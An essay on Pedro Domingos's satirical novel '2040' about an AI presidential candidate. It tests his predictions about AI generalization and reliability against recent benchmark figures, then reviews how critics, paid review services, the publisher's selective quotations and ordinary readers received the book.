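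The hardest test used a standard collection of facts about 14,541 people, places and other things. Shah and Zadrozny hid some direct links and had the program recover them in two steps. It scored 0.33 on a measure that averages one divided by the rank of the right answer, the same score as a program that always ranked the right answer third. They weren't trying to beat specialized systems. The results show that the equations work as Domingos says, at least for simple rules, and that learned embeddings still make plenty of mistakes. None of the three experiments involved a chatbot, so his claim about hallucination remains untested in chatbots.

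Language models have improved a great deal since 2024. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out unfamiliar environments, which is close to what Domingos meant by generalizability. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), humans could solve all the environments and the best models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent with the standard setup and 100 percent with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Domingos's prediction that generalization would continue to elude such models looks wrong, at least in its plain sense.

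He might reply that these are no longer bare language models, since developers train them further by trial and error and let them run code. That is true, and it fits his view that scaling alone wouldn't be enough. But developers reached this point by building on language models, which he had said wouldn't get us there, and they didn't use tensor logic.

The reliability half of his claim has held up better. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 percent. That is a huge gain in about a year, but the work still falls short of a professional's on more than half the projects. OpenAI,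 in *Research acceleration* (November 2026), estimates that in October its agents, working unaided, completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. Agents like these can be very useful to a company, but it has to check their work.

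If these rates keep rising, this half of the prediction may fail too. For now, it is hard to reconcile with his politics. Domingos says that the danger comes from incompetent AI and that language models will stay unreliable, and companies are giving those models longer and more important jobs every few months. If he is right, that is a reason for more outside checks on AI, but he has not argued for any.

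## How did reviewers and AI researchers receive it?

Most reviewers enjoyed *2040*, though many of them thought Domingos had gone too far with Raging Bull. Aaronson and Clegg, who both already knew Domingos, wrote the two most detailed reviews from outside the book trade.

Aaronson began with low expectations and, during the first couple of chapters, feared a whole book of "tweet-like witticisms", but he warmed to it as he read on. He thinks Domingos is at his best when he stops "taking potshots at the libs" and tries to imagine how AI will change ordinary lives, including what children will aspire to do. He notes that PresiBot would have been comic science fiction five years earlier, but that someone could now plausibly build it from existing language models.

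Aaronson's main objection is that Domingos makes the comparison between AI and human presidents unfair. The novel invites readers to consider whether an AI might make a better president than a human, but its human candidate, Raging Bull, wants to kill or expel most of the population. Aaronson also complains that Domingos has replaced Donald Trump's Republican Party with a moderate party "of Pedro's dreams". The opening debate complicates this complaint, because populists evidently still exist in 2040 as PresiBot's primary rivals, although Domingos keeps them offstage. The first complaint is harder to answer. A reader who prefers PresiBot to Raging Bull might not prefer it to a dull but decent human, a choice a real country is more likely to face.

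Clegg gave the novel four stars on Pop Science Books. He had not been very enthusiastic about *The Master Algorithm*, but he thinks the novel conveys the mixture of promise and hype around AI excellently, and he admires its portrait of the entrepreneur and the technical founder. Characters in this kind of satire are often too exaggerated to care about. Clegg wanted to know what happened to these ones next and would read a sequel. He calls Raging Bull the "fly in the ointment". He can see what Domingos is exaggerating, but he can't believe that such a candidate would be neck and neck in the polls. (Clegg knows the premise from the inside, having written a short story of his own about a robot running for US president.)

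### The reviews that authors can buy

Jane Friedman's *Paid professional book reviews*, a guide for authors, says that only a tiny percentage of submitted self-published books receive an unpaid professional review, because traditional publishers secure most of the coverage. Several outlets therefore sell reviews to authors, and at least one review of *2040* came from such a program.

Kirkus Reviews labels its review "Kirkus Indie", the name of its program for reviews that authors buy, at prices that now start at $450 for a standard one. Kirkus promises in its customer agreement to do its best to be impartial, but it also lets the customer decline publication. The anonymous reviewer calls *2040* "a deft and enjoyable satire" and credits Domingos with keeping "the preachiness to a minimum", which few of the other reviewers would say. The review also describes Raging Bull as a Lakota chief whose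 opponent accuses him of not being Native American, although the publisher's blurb calls him a fake. Kirkus's editors did select the review for its magazine, where they typically run the strongest reviews.

It is less clear whether the *Publishers Weekly* review was paid for. The magazine chooses some self-published books to review itself, but its reviewers also write BookLife Reviews, which authors pay for. BookLife (2024) was charging $399 for most books that April, kept each review private until the author chose to release it, and guaranteed a positive one-sentence takeaway. It says that its reviews are not *Publishers Weekly* reviews and that authors must credit quotations to BookLife. The novel's publisher, BookBaby, credits a quotation praising the book's "convincing industry language" to *Publishers Weekly*. If BookBaby's page follows BookLife's rule, the review was unpaid, but the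 quotation alone doesn't show whether it does.

Gardner's review appeared in Independent Book Review, which accepts about five of the 500 books that authors submit free each month. The site also sells guaranteed reviews, and buyers can use the quotes in their marketing, according to its *How We Work With Publishers and Publicists*. Nothing in Gardner's review shows whether it was paid for. Reedsy charges authors $50 to offer a book to its pool of reviewers, with no guarantee that any of them will review it. In *Worth reading*, a Reedsy reviewer found the novel fun but thought the middle strayed from the point. The reviewer also wanted more believable characters with different opinions about an AI president.

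Paying for a review doesn't guarantee a good one, and a favorable paid review may well be honest. But authors can withhold the paid reviews they dislike, so readers can't tell whether an author bought two reviews and both were good, or bought four and released only the two good ones. There is no sign that Domingos suppressed a review, but there wouldn't be one if he had. Praise from Kirkus therefore deserves less weight than praise from Aaronson or Clegg, who could publish their complaints whether Domingos liked them or not.

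### How the publisher quoted them

The reviewers also published complaints, which BookBaby left out. It quotes Aaronson as writing "I confess I enjoyed 2040. The plot is tightly constructed, the dialogue crackles", followed by an ellipsis and his remark that the action moves. The ellipsis removes his qualification that the dialogue crackles "certainly for a CS professor writing a first novel", and his opinion that "the satire at least provokes chuckles". In the review, the passage also opens with "Having said all that", which refers to his criticism of the politics.

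Aaronson did enjoy the book, but the quotation in the advertisement makes him sound more impressed than he was and leaves out his opinion of the satire. Seth Finkelstein noticed the same quotation on the book's Amazon page and told Aaronson in the comments. Aaronson replied to another part of the comment but didn't mention the quotation.

Clegg wrote that the novel was "in many ways" an excellent satire, but BookBaby also dropped that qualification, beginning its quotation at "excellent". It credits him to "Popular Science", which is easy to mistake for the American magazine. Compliments from *New Scientist* and *Times Higher Education* further down the page don't name the novel. The *Times Higher Education* one praises Domingos as a guide to the "backstage areas" of a subject, which sounds much more like *The Master Algorithm*.

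### What ordinary readers thought

Readers were less enthusiastic than the quotations suggest. In February 2026 the novel had 105 ratings on Goodreads, averaging about 3.3 stars out of five. Three stars was the most common rating. Forty-seven readers gave it four or five stars, and 21 gave it one or two. Another 9,598 people had marked it as "want to read". Many of them probably just entered a giveaway, because Goodreads giveaways add the book to entrants' lists and the marketing plan on NetGalley included giveaways.

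Many of the written reviews come from readers who received free advance copies through NetGalley. They often call the book quick and funny, and often complain that the characters are thin and the ending too tidy. Several criticize how the women are written. One NetGalley reader counts "maybe 3 speaking women characters and together they comprise half a person". That is harsh on Emilia Hernández, who asks the best questions in the opening debate, but the complaint has some basis, since someone shushes KumbAI's Emma Zong when she tries to speak.

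Readers disagreed about the technology as well. A Goodreads reviewer with a background in software and AI found it "very surface-level and almost corny". Another thought PresiBot was already out of date in August 2024, since no bot ten years later would need a person constantly watching and overriding it. Two years on, companies still need people to check their AI agents' work, so Ethan's panic button is not out of date yet. One NetGalley reviewer complained of a "dense academic style" and recommended the book to enthusiasts of technology forecasting, but mentioned no characters or events. Nearly everyone else describes a fast farce made mostly of dialogue, so this reviewer may not have read much of the book.

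### The objections to the politics

Some readers thought the jokes were all aimed at one political side. A Goodreads reviewer who liked the book said parts of it felt like the right wing's version of what happens "if 'wokeism' takes over". Aaronson warned that anyone hoping for a fair-minded skewering of American politics would be "deeply disappointed", unless they were as far to the right as Domingos. Kezia Mason, commenting on his review, argued that an author who has to invent a Republican Party to promote his politics should ask himself some serious questions about them. Finkelstein suspected the novel was an old kind of science fiction, in which libertarian heroes use a new gadget to defeat collectivist villains. But the gadget that wins in *2040* takes its instructions from the crowd, which fits poorly with individualism.

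Plenty of readers on the other side of politics enjoyed the novel. One five-star review on Goodreads calls it a tonic against "the orange threat to democracy", meaning Trump. The Reading Cafe's reviewer saw it as a satire on the previous eight years of American politics. Another Goodreads reader was delighted that Domingos had given the traits of real candidates to characters from the opposite party.

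That last reading has some merit. Raging Bull is an outsider with a huge online following who takes over a party whose establishment tried to stop him. He marched on Washington, and he boasts that he is "the best thing that ever happened to Native Americans". He may partly be the Trump figure that Aaronson missed. If so, Domingos still makes him the Democrats' nominee, which makes their voters look foolish for choosing him.

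The other complaint is that the novel caricatures Native Americans. Gardner thinks Domingos harps on indigeneity and colonization "rather thickly" and warns that the flippancy could put some readers off. He also thinks the joke of Ethan's arrest comes close to disrespect for people whose history Ethan doesn't share. Several Goodreads reviewers are blunter. One found the book "a little prejudiced against Native Americans", and another, who lives in Silicon Valley and has worked in politics, thought Raging Bull was so overdone that he became offensive. A NetGalley reader first put the book down partly because it showed Native Americans without "any dignity or respect", but was hooked on the third attempt and gave it four stars.

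The obvious defense is that the satire targets Raging Bull as a white impostor. His 1/1024 ancestry almost certainly alludes to Senator Elizabeth Warren, who in 2018 published a DNA analysis that put a Native American ancestor six to ten generations back. Ten generations would make her 1/1024 Native American. The Cherokee Nation criticized her for using the test, so mocking such claims doesn't necessarily mean mocking Native people. In the novel's opening chapter on Reedsy, Hernández also cites a chief of the Anacostans who says that Raging Bull isn't a real Native American and doesn't speak for them.

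But that chief never appears in the debate, and his name is Tommy Hawk. The scene also gets laughs from a real tradition when Raging Bull's followers delay the television debate with a sun dance, a ceremony sacred to the Lakota. A joke about a white man in a costume still displays the costume, and Domingos makes little effort to separate the two.

Native readers would be the best judges of whether the joke works. None of the first thirty Goodreads reviews or the featured NetGalley reviews is by someone who identifies as Native American.

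Domingos had a chance to answer objections in an August 2024 interview on Machine Learning Street Talk. An eleven-minute chapter called "Satire as a shield for criticism?" is apparently about whether a satirist can deflect objections by saying he was joking, but the episode notes don't include his answer. That defense would be stronger if the book claimed only to be a farce. BookBaby's blurb also promises to show readers "how to break out of this cycle" of political polarization, and to do that, the book needs some readers from the side it mocks.

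### AI researchers and podcast hosts

Two well-known writers on computing endorsed the novel before it came out. Christos Papadimitriou, a theoretical computer scientist who co-wrote the graphic novel *Logicomix*, called *2040* "fun and well written" and predicted it would be a hit. It had 105 ratings on Goodreads after eighteen months, which is not a hit by the standard of Domingos's *The Master Algorithm*. Steven Levy, a journalist who has written histories of hackers and of Facebook, said that the most devastating satires come from people who know the absurdities close up, and that Domingos is "funnier than ChatGPT's hallucinations". NetGalley lists both quotes as advance praise, which publishers and authors usually ask for. On Goodreads, one of Domingos's former machine-learning students reported several real laughs but took off a star for the predictable ending.

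Podcast hosts mostly used the book as a starting point for discussing Domingos's opinions. Machine Learning Street Talk spent about 28 minutes on it, including the discussion of satire, in an episode lasting more than two hours. Much of the rest covered regulation, language and rival approaches to AI. London Futurists introduced it as a novel that ridicules "Big Tech and also American politics", while Eye on AI focused more on what an AI candidate would mean for democracy. Keen saw a hopeful side to the book in its investigation of how AI could "truly democratize" American politics. A week before the 2024 election, Domingos also appeared at New York University's business school to talk with the data scientist Foster Provost. NYU Stern's *Fireside Chat Pedro Domingos* (2024) describes him as the author of *2040* and doesn't mention *The Master Algorithm*.

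Aaronson is the only named reviewer or endorser who had worked on AI safety, but he hardly writes about it. He notes that the heroes are trying to put the country "under the control of a frequently-glitching piece of software", but his concern is that some readers won't root for them, especially since the software is a Republican. He comes closest to asking whether PresiBot would be safe in office when he asks about classified briefings.

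In a related comment to Aaronson, Finkelstein wrote that AI systems will contain political values, and that some people on the right agree with their opponents about this but want the values to be their own. He asked whether the novel dealt thoughtfully with that choice. Aaronson replied that the book has "fairly thoughtful speculation" about how AI will affect ordinary people, which did not answer the question. Domingos's answer is arguably PresiBot 2.0, which takes its values from whoever is watching.
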